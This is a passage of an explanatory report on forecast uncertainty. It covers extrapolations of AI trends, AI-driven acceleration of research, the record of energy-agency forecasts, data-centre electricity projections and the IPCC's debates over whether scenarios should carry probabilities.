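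*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with figures OpenAI and Google have released about their internal AI use. Naam's reconstruction of the METR trend gives a horizon of 27 hours at 80% reliability on 1 September. The companies' data imply about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. When he compares the same models, the gaps are still 33-fold and 41-fold. OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

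The gap in level is less surprising than it looks, because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and METR says they are much cleaner than real work. Some tasks that employees give to AI may also be impossible for anyone. The slower growth is the more serious challenge, because a constant difference between clean and messy tasks would leave the slope unchanged. However, the evidence for slower growth covers only a few months at one company.

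### AI that speeds up AI research

A different kind of break would occur if AI systems made AI research faster, because progress would then speed up further progress. Suppose that algorithms become three times as efficient each year and training compute grows 4.6-fold, so that effective compute grows 13.8-fold a year. If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic research, a year would bring two years' worth of algorithmic gains, or 9-fold, and effective compute would grow 41-fold, which is 1.4 times the old pace on a logarithmic scale. Overall progress would therefore not double in speed unless compute also grew faster.

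A constant speed-up makes the line on a logarithmic chart steeper but keeps it straight. Feedback bends it. Let *A* be the efficiency of algorithms, starting at 1, and let its growth rate depend on how far it has come:

growth rate of *A* = *g* × *A*ⁿ

Here *g* is today's growth rate, which is 1.10 a year in natural logarithms for a threefold annual gain. If *n* is positive, better AI speeds up research more than the growing difficulty of finding new ideas slows it down, and if *n* is negative, the difficulty has the larger effect. For nonzero *n*, the solution is *A* = (1 − *n* × *g* × *t*)^(−1/*n*), where *t* is time in years. Each tenfold gain in efficiency makes research 26% faster when *n* is 0.1 and 21% slower when *n* is −0.1.

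| | Algorithmic gain after 1 year | Algorithmic gain after 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| *n* = −0.1 | 2.8-fold | 80-fold |
| *n* = 0 (ordinary exponential) | 3.0-fold | 243-fold |
| *n* = 0.1 | 3.2-fold | 2,900-fold |

All three curves start at the same speed, and after a year the difference between them is smaller than the error in any published estimate of algorithmic progress. After five years they differ by a factor of 36. With *n* at 0.1 the formula reaches infinity after about nine years, so it can't hold for that long. Chips, power or the time experiments take would limit growth first.

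A pilot survey by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely such an acceleration is, defined as effective compute growing as much in two years, before 2029, as it had in the six years from 2018 to the start of 2024. The median answer was 20% among eight experts in AI forecasting and 8% among ten superforecasters. Both groups expected any acceleration to come mainly from post-training methods and thought a similar speed-up in physical compute was unlikely. Spread evenly over the years to 2029, the medians are equivalent to a chance of about 2% to 6% a year for this kind of break. The sample is very small, but the 10% a year in the opening example looks reasonable as a total for all kinds of break.

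The groups' forecasts were closer together when they assumed that AI would outperform human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, with a median of 20.5% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters. The experts' median hardly changed, so even that result would not persuade most of them that a threefold acceleration was coming.

Evidence from inside the companies is mixed. In November 2026, after an assessment with unusual access to Anthropic, METR concluded that AI might be speeding up the company's AI progress by a factor of two, Newsroom America reports. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The figures from OpenAI and Google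 suggest a smaller speedup, since Naam finds that their models reliably complete only short pieces of internal work. But those figures don't measure the speedup itself, and a model could help researchers a great deal by completing thousands of ten-minute tasks.

The speed-up is hard to measure even with full access. In May, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and earlier METR research had shown that people's answers to such surveys are poorly calibrated. Inferring the speed-up from code output is uncertain too. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, uses Anthropic's reported growth in code to estimate the plausible gain for its researchers. His estimate depends on how strictly the rest of the job limits them. If coding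 takes half of a researcher's time and the other half is a strict bottleneck, even instant coding can only double the amount of code produced. A larger rise would mean that the bottleneck is looser or that some of the code goes to waste. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

Forecasters also need to know whether a speed-up is a single jump or a lasting change in slope. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew the chart from METR's Anthropic assessment with different trend lines. The data fit a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. METR argues against a jump alone. Whether the slope changed matters more than the size of the jump, because a jump raises every later point on a logarithmic chart by the same amount, while a steeper slope adds more each year. Outsiders can't yet estimate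 the new slope because there have been so few models since the change and most of the evidence is redacted.

### Slowing down on purpose

Developers can also choose to slow down, and Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it would delay pretraining. A delay shifts the growth curve later without changing its slope. If training compute grows 3.4-fold a year, a one-month pause leaves it about 10% below its original path at every later date, and a three-month pause leaves it 26% below.

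These effects are small compared with the width of Epoch AI's bands. The median band's 2030 cluster costs nearly seven times as much as the conservative band's, and the whole industry would have to stop for about a year and a half to close that gap. A pause by one company has even less effect, because a competitor may do the year's largest training run instead. The company can also keep collecting chips during the pause and then train a larger model than it had planned.

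Feedback makes a delay set algorithms back further. In the example with *n* at 0.1, algorithms improve more than twice as fast after five years as they do today. A month's delay then leaves them 18% behind the original path, compared with 9% on the ordinary exponential. A company that expects such an acceleration would therefore expect a pause of the same length to have a larger effect.

None of the three Epoch AI bands includes a pause that applies to every developer at once, such as one required by law. Such a pause would lower spending, the total number of models and the number of models near the frontier together. The conservative band also combines low values of these inputs, but for commercial reasons, so news about AI revenue would not show whether a pause was becoming more likely.

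### What past trends can rule out

Defenders of trend extrapolation reply that the growth trend in training compute has continued through large changes in method. Epoch AI's five-year back-test from data before GPT-3 came fairly close to the 2024 counts despite the arrival of large language models. METR's trend has also remained exponential, although its rate has changed.

This record is evidence against the view that any new method will derail a forecast, but weaker evidence about rarer breaks. If the chance of a break were 10% a year, five years would pass without one 59% of the time. The chance of five years without a break falls below 5% only if the yearly chance of a break is above about 45%. Treating the whole period from 2010 to 2024 as free of breaks lowers that threshold to about 19%.

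The same record can also be used to estimate the chance of a break. If a forecaster starts by treating every yearly chance of a break from 0% to 100% as equally likely, and then sees 14 years without one, the chance of five more years without a break is 15/20, or 75%. With the coverage figures from the opening example, the bands would then contain about 68% of outcomes. That is better than 60%, but it relies on the trend having had no breaks since 2010. Forecasters tend to extrapolate smooth trends, and irregular ones are charted less often, so a record without breaks partly reflects which trends forecasters chose.

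Trends in broad quantities also continue through changes that break trends in narrow ones. When OpenAI moved compute from pretraining to experiments, the change showed up in the size of its final run but not in its total spending. A good forecasting record on total compute is therefore weak support for a forecast of the largest run, and weaker still for a forecast of how many models will exceed a fixed threshold.

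Forecasters may also fail to notice a break for some time. Grok 4 is still the largest known training run. If the largest run had kept growing 4.6-fold a year since then, it would now be nearly nine times the size of Grok 4's. Either the trend has slowed or a developer has trained a much larger model without publishing how much compute it used, and forecasters can't tell which from the public record.

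The back-test is least informative about AI-driven research. It ends in 2024, when AI systems contributed little to designing their successors, so it could not have detected the kind of feedback that METR is now trying to measure at Anthropic.

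## How often did energy forecasts stay inside their ranges?

AI forecasts are too recent for anyone to measure how often outcomes fall inside their bands. Energy agencies have published a central case with higher and lower alternatives for decades, so researchers can check those ranges against what happened. In the US Energy Information Administration's outlooks published between 2003 and 2014, an average of about 14% of actual values fell between the lowest and highest cases.

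### How the EIA builds its cases

The EIA produces its Annual Energy Outlook with a computer model of American energy supply and demand. The reference case assumes that current laws and regulations stay in force. For each alternative, or side case, analysts change one or a few assumptions, such as economic growth, the world oil price or the pace of technological progress, and run the model again.

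Side cases usually change one input at a time, which is the opposite of stacking. A case with high oil prices, for example, keeps economic growth and technology at their reference values, so it shows the effect of one surprise. In reality, several inputs differ from their reference values at once. Kaack, Apt and colleagues note in *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting* (2017) that side cases differ less from the reference case than they would if analysts changed several assumptions together.

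The EIA does not intend the range between its cases to contain any particular share of outcomes. But in its 2017 outlook, it wrote that it "addresses the uncertainty inherent in energy projections by developing side cases". It also treats the reference case as its best estimate when it reviews its past errors.

### Building intervals from past errors

Kaack and colleagues asked whether the EIA's record of errors would give a better range than its cases. They collected the outlooks from 1982 to 2016 and the actual values from 1985 to 2015 for 18 quantities, including fuel prices, coal production, electricity sales and the energy used in homes. The basic method dates from 1971, and hurricane forecasters use it to draw the "cone of uncertainty" around a storm's likely track. It has four steps:

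1. Calculate the relative error of every past forecast, which is the forecast divided by the actual value, minus 1.
2. Group the errors by horizon, the number of years between the forecast and the outcome, because errors grow with distance.
3. Measure the spread of the errors at each horizon.
4. Put that spread around the new forecast.

Suppose past five-year forecasts of electricity sales had errors with a standard deviation of 5% of actual sales. On a bell curve, 80% of errors lie within 1.28 standard deviations, or 6.4%. If the new outlook forecasts sales of 4,000 billion kilowatt-hours in five years, the 80% interval runs from 4,000/1.064 to 4,000/0.936, or about 3,760 to 4,270 billion.

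For prices, Kaack and colleagues used the logarithm of the ratio between forecast and outcome, because price errors are lopsided. They compared four versions of the method:

| Version | Centre of the interval | Source of the width | Quantities for which it was best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw errors | Reference case, corrected for past bias | Past errors as they occurred | 2 |
| Centred errors | Reference case | Past errors, shifted so that their median is zero | 4 |
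| Bell curve from errors | Reference case | Standard deviation of past errors | 9 |
| Bell curve from history | Reference case | Standard deviation of past changes in the quantity itself | 3 |

They estimated the spreads from data up to 2002 and tested the intervals on the outlooks from 2003 to 2014. They left out 2009 because the EIA revised its reference case that year without updating the side cases.

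### The scoring rule

Coverage alone is a poor way to compare ranges, because a forecaster can always reach 100% by making the range enormous. Kaack and colleagues used the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which rewards a forecast for being both narrow and close to the outcome. If *y* is the outcome, and *X* and *X*′ are two values drawn independently from the forecast, then

CRPS = average of |*X* − *y*| − ½ × average of |*X* − *X*′|

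The first term is the typical distance between the forecast and the outcome. The second gives credit for admitting uncertainty. Lower scores are better, and for a single-number forecast the score is simply the size of the error. Here is how it treats three forecasts, two of which consist of three equally likely values:

| Forecast | Score if the outcome is 100 | Score if the outcome is 120 |
|---|---|---|
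| 100 only | 0 | 20 |
| 90, 100 or 110 | 2.2 | 15.6 |
| 70, 100 or 130 | 6.7 | 13.3 |

The wide forecast costs something when the central value is right and pays off when it is wrong.

To score the EIA's cases, Kaack and colleagues took the reference case and the highest and lowest values from any case in each year, and treated the three as equally likely. The highest and lowest values may come from different cases in different years.

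### How the EIA's range compared

The envelope scored only slightly better than the reference case alone. For each of the 18 quantities, the best version based on past errors beat the envelope with at least 95% confidence. The bell curve from past errors was best or second best for 14 of them.

The 14% coverage figure is an average over all quantities at horizons of two to nine years. If the errors followed a bell curve centred on the reference case, a range that contained 14% of outcomes would extend about 0.17 standard deviations on either side. It would have to be about seven times as wide to contain 80%.

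Kaack and colleagues also tried a more generous reading, in which the case furthest from the reference marks one standard deviation of a bell curve. The error-based intervals still performed clearly better for 17 quantities. For petroleum consumption, the confidence that they were better was only 74%.

The envelope also varied greatly in width from one outlook to the next, and tended to be wider when the EIA published more cases. The range could therefore widen because the agency published more cases, even if it was no more uncertain.

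### Where the error-based method was weak

Correcting for past bias usually made forecasts worse. The raw-error version, which includes this correction, significantly outperformed the EIA's envelope for only six of the 18 quantities. The EIA had overestimated coal prices for a long period and then underestimated them for another, so the errors formed two clusters with few values near zero. A bell curve doesn't fit that pattern, and the average error doesn't match either period.

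The method assumes that future errors will resemble past ones. Kaack and colleagues warn that this may not hold, because the energy system, regulations and the EIA's model all change. Several outlooks in a row missed the rapid rise in American oil production during the shale boom. A bell curve may also understate extreme errors, which are common in energy forecasting.

The sample is also small, with 11 outlooks at short horizons and only five at nine years. One surprise can make several consecutive outlooks miss, but the significance test treated the scores as independent, so the 95% confidence is probably too high. This barely affects the main result, because 14% coverage is far below what a reader would expect from a high–low range.

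The scores show only that the error-based intervals described the uncertainty better than the EIA's cases did, not that an error-based 80% interval would contain 80% of outcomes.

Forecasters of AI compute have too few past errors for most versions of the method. The version that draws a bell curve from history needs only the quantity's own past values, but an eight-year series has just three pairs of years five years apart, and the periods they span overlap.

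### Did the errors lean one way?

Older American forecasts also missed. *Methods to Address Uncertainty in Forecasting Future Values* (2013) compares forecasts made between 1960 and 1980 with the energy the United States used in 2000. Even the forecasts with fairly wide bands failed to include that figure. The paper was background material for a workshop organised by the Center for Climate and Energy Decision Making, which later supported Kaack's study.

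The same material gives overconfidence as one explanation. In laboratory studies, people gave ranges for facts such as the length of the Panama Canal. Ranges meant to contain the truth half the time typically did so 20% to 40% of the time. The truth should have fallen outside the widest ranges in 2% of cases, but it did so in 5% to 50%. The participants were guessing unfamiliar facts, so these percentages don't transfer directly to professional modellers, but the modellers' ranges were also too narrow.

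The EIA's errors ran in one direction for years and then often reversed. The agency greatly underestimated electricity sales in the 1990s. Then sales stopped growing, and a forecast that repeated the latest value did better than the reference case. This "no change" forecast beat the reference case for 10 of the 18 quantities. Kaack and colleagues think this reflects an unusual decade in which several trends broke, so it is not a general reason to assume no change.

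The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises mostly wealthy governments, has a longer international record. Lopez and colleagues compared its annual World Energy Outlooks with what happened between 1993 and 2022, in a 2025 paper called *Paving the way towards a sustainable future or lagging behind?* They separate outlook scenarios, which follow current policy, from normative scenarios, which show how the world could meet goals such as the Paris Agreement. Pielke (2025), in *Hits and Misses*, gives his own reading of their data:

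- **Total energy demand:** the outlook scenarios tracked it well. The normative scenarios had demand levelling off around 2020, and it kept rising.
- **Coal power:** the outlooks of 2006 to 2008 projected a huge expansion. By 2010 the IEA had cut that projection substantially, and it cut again between 2020 and 2022.
- **Solar power:** the world added far more capacity each year than even the normative scenarios projected.
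- **Nuclear power:** output has been below every normative scenario since 2010.

Solar is the clearest case of forecasts erring in one direction. Even the normative scenarios, which were supposed to be ambitious about clean energy, were far too low. Pielke blames a failure to imagine how fast the technology and its economics could improve. The IEA hopes that its normative scenarios will influence governments, so nuclear power may have fallen short of them partly because governments never adopted the necessary policies.

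Data centres are a single, fast-growing use of electricity, so the IEA's good record on total demand is weak evidence that forecasts for data centres will be accurate. Actual growth could exceed one projection after another, as it did for solar, or forecasters could raise their figures sharply and soon have to lower them, as they did for coal in 2008.

### The IEA's cases for data centres

In April 2025 the IEA published four cases for future electricity use by the world's data centres. Its model starts from industry projections of server shipments. The 2035 figures below come from the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, except the Base Case value, which is calculated from the statement that the Lift-Off Case is about 45% higher.

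| Case | Main assumptions | Use in 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Lift-Off | Faster AI adoption, more resilient supply chains | Over 1,700 TWh |
| Base | Current trends in AI, investment and supply limits | About 1,200 TWh |
| High Efficiency | Same demand for AI as in the Base Case, faster efficiency gains | About 970 TWh |
| Headwinds | Slower AI adoption, local bottlenecks | About 700 TWh |

The IEA's Base Case projected that data centres would use 945 TWh of electricity in 2030, up from 415 TWh in 2024. Cyprus Mail's *Tariff wars threaten data centre boom, slow AI growth* (2025) gives 670 TWh for the Headwinds Case. In the Lift-Off Case, consumption reaches about 1,250 TWh, triple the 2024 level. The IEA did not assign a probability to any of its four cases.

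A year later the IEA hardly changed its central figure. Its follow-up report, *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer, Singh and colleagues, 2026), keeps the same four cases. The new Base Case reaches 950 TWh in 2030, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Consumption grew 17% in 2025, to 485 TWh, in line with the agency's projection.

The IEA narrowed its range for 2030 in a year when other forecasters were raising theirs. It left its Base Case almost unchanged, even though five technology companies planned to raise their capital spending by 75% in 2026, because it argues that shortages will hold construction back. The fast memory that AI chips need should stay scarce until at least the end of 2027, and transformers and grid connections take years to obtain. Spencer and colleagues therefore moved the Lift-Off Case closer to the Base Case in the near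 term, but say that growth after 2030 could be higher than they expected.

### BloombergNEF's revisions

BloombergNEF (BNEF) has published several figures that are easy to mix up, because they come from different models, cover different areas and use different units:

| Published | Figure | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 78 GW by 2035 | US data centres |
| December 2025 | 106 GW by 2035 | US data centres |
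| July 2026 | 118 GW by 2030, 194 GW by 2035 | US data centres, base forecast from announced projects |
| July 2026 | 207 GW by 2033 | US share of an upper bound from expected AI chip sales |
| November 2026 | 2,354 TWh in 2035 | Electricity used by data centres worldwide |

The 2035 base forecast rose by 83% from December 2025 to July 2026. The 2030 forecast rose by 52%, so the December figure for 2030 must have been about 78 GW. BNEF had given the same figure for 2035 only eight months before the December forecast, as E&E News' *Data center boom may need 36% more power than previously thought* reported. The July forecast again brought the growth forward, with more capacity in 2030 than the December forecast had in 2035.

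BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF's New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) describes the 207 GW figure as the capacity that chip sales would imply between 2023 and 2033 if nothing else limited construction. That is 63 GW above the base forecast for 2033, and BNEF attributes the gap to energy constraints. The true shortfall would be larger, because the chip scenario counts only AI servers while the base forecast counts all data centres. BNEF introduced this scenario in July 2026, so its earlier forecasts had no such upper bound to test the new ones against.

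The biggest reason for the July revision was that developers had announced another 101 GW of American projects since December. Utility Dive also reports that BNEF's starting level was too low. Installed capacity passed 47 GW at the end of 2025, 16% more than BNEF had forecast, and almost every region had more than expected. Texas had 8.9 GW, against a forecast of 7.4 GW.

### Are the new central cases inside the old ranges?

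The IEA's new central case for the world in 2030 is well inside the agency's 2025 range and very close to the old Base Case. This is only a modest success, since the same agency made both projections with the same kind of model. Growth over one year was also close to the projection, which is better evidence, although the cases had barely begun to separate by 2025.

For 2035, however, BloombergNEF's *Data Center Power Demand Is Set to Surge, Raising New Climate Challenges* (2026) gives 2,354 TWh, about twice the IEA's 2025 Base Case and more than a third above its highest case, Lift-Off. In July, TechSpot's *Data centers on track to consume 20% of US power by 2035* (2026) had already cited a worldwide estimate of up to 1,935 TWh, also above the Lift-Off Case.

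American forecasts have left their old ranges faster. Rhodium Group's *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers* (April 2026) reports that recent estimates exceed the largest ones of a year earlier. Rhodium therefore added a high case in which demand grows 25% to 30% faster per year than in its baseline. Data centres then take 14% of American power generation in 2030 and 18% in 2035, compared with 10% and 12% in the baseline. Three months later, BNEF's central forecast was 12% of electricity consumption in 2030 and 20% in 2035, according to James. BNEF's 2030 share is between Rhodium's two cases, and its 2035 share is slightly above the high case. Consumption is a little smaller than generation, so the 2035 miss is narrow.

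BNEF's American forecast is also hard to reconcile with the IEA's global one. Berkeley Lab's percentages for 2030 imply that the United States will use roughly 5,500 TWh of electricity that year, so BNEF's 12% would be 660 TWh. American data centres used about 185 TWh in 2024, according to the IEA's 2025 figures. The increase of 475 TWh would be nearly 90% of the global growth in the IEA's Base Case by 2030, but the IEA expected the American share to be under half. BNEF's figure would fit comfortably within the IEA's Lift-Off Case.

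Forecasters have mostly revised their estimates upward. James reports that the research institute EPRI more than doubled its 2024 estimate, and that analysts at S&P raised theirs by more than a third between October and April. The forecasters are responding to the same wave of announced projects, so their revisions are not independent evidence of a solar-style underestimate. Their estimates still differ widely. Utility Dive reports a spread of about 100 GW among outside estimates for 2030, which is nearly as large as BNEF's central figure, and that figure falls in the middle.

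The announced projects may also be a poor guide to what companies will build. Of the 100 largest American projects, 52, totalling 87 GW, belong to companies that have never built a data centre. Some developers may ask several utilities for power for the same site, which would make demand look larger than it is. James also says that developers may delay or cancel close to half of the data centres planned for 2026. If many of the projects are never built, the 2035 forecasts could fall as quickly as the IEA's coal projections did after 2008.

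## How has the IPCC used scenarios without probabilities?

In 2000, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, published 40 scenarios of future greenhouse-gas emissions with no probabilities and no central case, and advised readers not to construct one. Energy agencies, by contrast, usually treat their reference case as a best estimate. Researchers have argued about the IPCC's choice ever since, especially over RCP8.5, a later high-emissions scenario that many readers took for the likely future.

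### What emissions scenarios are for

A climate model calculates how the atmosphere, oceans and land respond to greenhouse gases. It can't calculate how much gas people will emit, which depends on population, economic growth, technology and policy, so modellers supply an emissions scenario as input. When research groups all use the same few scenarios, differences between their results come from the climate models rather than the emissions. Other researchers then use the calculated temperatures and rainfall to study harvests, floods or the cost of cutting emissions.

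The IPCC does give probabilities within a scenario. For RCP8.5, its 2013 best estimate was 4.3°C of warming above pre-industrial levels by 2081–2100, with a "likely" range of 3.2°C to 5.4°C (McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather, 2026, *Factcheck*). The IPCC uses "likely" to mean a chance of at least about two in three. The range shows how uncertain the warming would be if emissions followed that path, but not how likely the path is. Epoch AI's shaded intervals have the same limit, since each one assumes that spending follows its band's path.

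### From 40 scenarios to seven

For the IPCC's *Emissions Scenarios* (2000), six modelling teams turned four written storylines into numerical scenarios. In the A1 storyline, economies grow fast, new technology spreads quickly, and world population peaks around 2050 and falls to about 7 billion by 2100. In A2, regions are more self-reliant and the population reaches 15 billion. None of the scenarios includes policies aimed at climate change, because the IPCC's instructions ruled them out.

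The IPCC told users to keep each scenario whole, and not to combine the population of one with the economic growth of another. A storyline groups inputs because its authors think they could plausibly occur together, whereas a stacked band groups them because they all push the result the same way.

The IPCC also warned that the distribution of the 40 scenarios gives no information about likelihood. Thirteen explore variations in energy technology, and 26 share assumptions with others from the same storyline. The number of scenarios that end near a given level of emissions therefore mostly reflects what the modellers chose to explore.

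Research groups outside the IPCC produced the later sets, which the IPCC then used in its assessments. In 2011 they published four "representative concentration pathways", or RCPs. The number in each name is the extra energy trapped by 2100, in watts per square metre. The "shared socioeconomic pathways" of 2017 added five accounts of how societies might develop. The newest set, for a round of climate modelling called CMIP7, has seven scenarios, which Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7*, define as follows:

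| Scenario | Emissions |
|---|---|
| High | As high as plausible, after governments reverse current climate policies |
| High-to-Low | Like High until the second half of the century, then a rapid fall to net zero CO₂ by 2100 |
| Medium | Policies stay as they were in 2025 |
| Medium-to-Low | Like Medium until 2040, then a gradual fall to net zero CO₂ by 2100 |
| Low | Low enough that warming is likely to stay below 2°C |
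| Very Low | Low enough to bring warming to 1.5°C by 2100, after exceeding it by as little as plausible |
| Low-to-Negative | Later cuts than in Very Low, a higher peak in warming, then a return to 1.5°C by 2100 |

An AI forecaster would call the Medium scenario the central case, because it extends current policies and trends. It leads to about 2.9°C of warming in 2100, according to *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather, 2026). Van Vuuren and colleagues still give no probabilities, arguing that these would need subjective judgements that many researchers don't share. But they say more about likelihood than the IPCC did in 2000. They require every scenario to be "plausible", meaning it has a non-negligible chance of occurring. They also expect High and Very Low to be less likely than the scenarios in between, because they designed both to push the limits of what is plausible.

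The range of warming in 2100 has narrowed at both ends, from 1.5–4.7°C in the previous set of scenarios to 1.6–3.3°C in the new one. Cheaper renewable energy, climate policies and recent emission trends have made the old top scenario implausible, while many of the old low scenarios no longer match what has happened in the 2020s. Uncertainty about the climate's response is still large. Estimates for the High scenario run from 2.5°C to 4.4°C, while the gap between High and Medium is only 0.4°C. *Scenarios for CMIP7*, from the IAMC consortium of scenario modellers, warns that warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100.

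### The 2001 dispute in *Nature*

In 2001 the IPCC projected that the world would warm by 1.4°C to 5.8°C between 1990 and 2100 without policies to limit climate change. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected to leaving such a range without probabilities, arguing in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001) that to combat global warming we must first assess how likely it is. The IPCC (2007) later summarised the main argument for assigning probabilities, which is that if experts don't, decision-makers inevitably will, without the experts' techniques for controlling well-known biases in judgement.

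These private guesses can differ widely. Suppose two planners correctly read the same published range, 1.4°C to 5.8°C, and want to know the chance of more than 5°C of warming. One treats every value in the range as equally likely and gets 18%. The other assumes a bell curve centred on the middle of the range, with each end three standard deviations away, and gets 3%.

Wigley and Raper, in *Interpretation of High Projections for Global-Mean Warming*, soon calculated probabilities for that range and found that values near either end were very unlikely. Their result favours the second planner, but it depends on treating emissions as uncertain in the same way as the climate's response. Nebojša Nakićenović, who had led the IPCC's 2000 report, and Arnulf Grübler, one of its authors, rejected that step. In *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001), they replied to Schneider that researchers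 should study all the potential outcomes and not try to guess the most likely one.

The argument against assigning probabilities is strongest for choices that people have yet to make. A hurricane forecaster can count past storms, and the storm does not react to the forecast. Emissions in 2100 depend on governments that read the forecasts. If experts gave high emissions a 5% chance because they expected strict policies, some governments might conclude that strict policies were unnecessary, and the 5% would then be too low. Researchers also disagree about the models, a situation the IPCC calls "deep uncertainty". Lempert and colleagues (2004) add that the usual approach, which assigns probabilities first and then ranks policies by their expected results, suits well-constrained problems but is much harder to use when experts can't agree on the probabilities.

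The dispute is partly about what a probability is. In its 2001 assessment, the IPCC described the probabilities of dangerous climate events as degrees of belief, based partly on evidence and partly on judgement, and called such judgement unavoidable. It also reported that some analysts would rather give no numbers until there are data to test them. For emissions in 2100, those data will arrive too late for anyone deciding now. Teams that leave out the numbers still have to make judgements. The 2000 team had to decide which scenarios were outlying "surprise" or "disaster" cases before excluding them, and the 2026 team had to decide that the old top scenario was implausible.

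### What users need

The two sides may also have had different users in mind. Parson (2008), in *Useful global-change scenarios*, compares climate scenarios with those that companies write for their own planning. A company's managers usually help to write their scenarios, so they know what each one means. The users of climate scenarios are too numerous and varied for that, and their needs conflict:

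- **People who manage the effects of climate change**, such as coastal planners, need to know what climate to prepare for. They may want a range that allows for the emission cuts governments will probably make.
- **National officials** also have to decide how far to cut emissions. For that decision, they need a wider range that doesn't assume the cuts in advance.
- **Energy companies and investors** are less uncertain about the climate than about which climate policies will be in force during the life of an investment.

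Schneider's argument fits a coastal planner, who has to choose the height of a sea wall and can't do much about global emissions. For an official who sets emissions policy, Grübler and Nakicenovic's argument fits better, because a probability for emissions would include a guess about the official's own decision.

Parson argues that because most users can't take part, scenario authors have to explain their reasoning in full, including their views on likelihood. Scenario teams had declined to say even whether emissions were more likely to fall in the middle of the range than at its ends, or how likely they were to fall outside it. They concealed these judgements with phrases such as "equally sound". Van Vuuren and colleagues now answer the first question, but on the second they say only that some possible futures may lie outside their range.

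Parson's strongest reason for stating probabilities is that it would make extreme cases easier to publish. Decision-makers often care most about those cases, but public scenarios rarely included them. For example, none examined a worldwide failure of economic development. If a worst case is given a probability of 2%, readers are less likely to mistake it for a forecast.

### Why detailed stories seem likely

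Storylines may also make readers too confident. Granger Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and a colleague argued in 2008 that the more detail a scenario contains, the more probable it seems to most people. But each added detail can only make a scenario less likely. If a storyline has five independent features that each have a 70% chance of coming true, the chance that all five do is only 17%. A reader who can picture how the features fit together may still find the whole story more convincing than any one of them.

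A vivid story also makes it harder to think of other routes to the same result. In the IPCC's scenarios, different combinations of population, growth and technology led to similar emissions. A reader who finds the A2 storyline far-fetched might dismiss high emissions altogether, even though fossil-fuelled growth in an A1 world could also produce them. Morgan and his colleague concluded that scenarios meant to widen people's view of the future probably narrow it. Their evidence that this happens to users of climate scenarios is indirect, because it comes from psychological experiments about judgement in general. Energy forecasts have usually given ranges that were too narrow, which is consistent with their view but has other explanations.

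In slides for a later talk, *Uncertainty in Global and Regional Emissions from the Energy System*, Morgan argues that forecasters can attach probabilities to regions of a chart but not to lines. Emissions will never follow a drawn curve exactly, so asking how likely a scenario is has no useful answer. Forecasters can usefully estimate how likely emissions are to end above a given curve, and Schneider's opponents could have been asked to do this without having to weigh one storyline against another.

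### How RCP8.5 became "business as usual"

RCP8.5 was the highest of the four pathways published in 2011. Its developers assumed no climate policy and aimed for roughly the 90th percentile of the no-policy scenarios then in the scientific literature. Detlef van Vuuren, who has long worked on emissions scenarios, told McSweeney and colleagues that it was always meant as a "low-probability, high-risk scenario".

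Some research papers nevertheless called RCP8.5 "business as usual", implying that it would be the likely outcome if governments did nothing. The mistake was easy to make because researchers who wanted to show a world without climate policy had only RCP8.5 to choose from. The warming effect stabilises in the two middle pathways, and the lowest needed deep cuts in emissions. RCP8.5 also resembled recent trends. Global CO₂ emissions had grown by 30% in the previous decade and coal use by nearly 50%, and emissions roughly followed the pathway until the early 2010s. The name "8.5" didn't indicate that the scenario was extreme.

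The 90th percentile could also mislead, because it described published scenarios, not outcomes. Suppose those scenarios were a fair sample of worlds without climate policy, so that emissions in such worlds had a 10% chance of exceeding RCP8.5. If there were a 20% chance of a century without climate policy, and emissions couldn't exceed RCP8.5 with climate policy, the overall chance of exceeding it would be 2%.

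Critics focused on the pathway's coal use. Two scientists wrote in 2017 that it would need to increase fivefold by 2100, which they called "exceptionally unlikely". In *Emissions*, a January 2020 commentary in *Nature*, Hausfather and Peters asked researchers to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome and argued that more realistic baselines would lead to better policy.

The climate scientist Michael Mann objected the same day in *The STORY about the ‘business as usual’ story is misleading* (2020). He noted that the commentary resembled an earlier article by Hausfather, which had put likely warming at around 3°C. The *Wall Street Journal* had since published an opinion piece that relied heavily on Hausfather's article and dismissed the need for rapid emission cuts. This is a reason to worry about how people will use the estimate, but not evidence that it is wrong. Gavin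 Schmidt, who directs NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, was less concerned. In *BAU wow wow* (2020), he was happy to drop the phrase "business as usual" but thought doing so would change little of substance.

The main scientific defence, *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* (2020), appeared in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that August. It reports that the pathway matched historical cumulative emissions to within 1%, and that it was the best match up to mid-century under current and stated policies. Cumulative emissions largely determine how much CO₂ warms the planet, so this is a good argument for using RCP8.5 to study physical risks over the next few decades.

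It is a weaker argument about 2100, because cumulative emissions respond slowly when a trend changes. Suppose emissions grow 2% a year for a decade, as projected, then stay flat for five years while the projection keeps rising. By the end, the projection is 10% too high for annual emissions but only 2% too high for the total. Annual emissions had in fact flattened, and over the past decade they have been closer to RCP4.5, one of the middle pathways. The study also called RCP8.5's emissions in 2100 "highly plausible". The designers of the 2026 set judged the emissions in its successor, SSP5-8.5, implausible.

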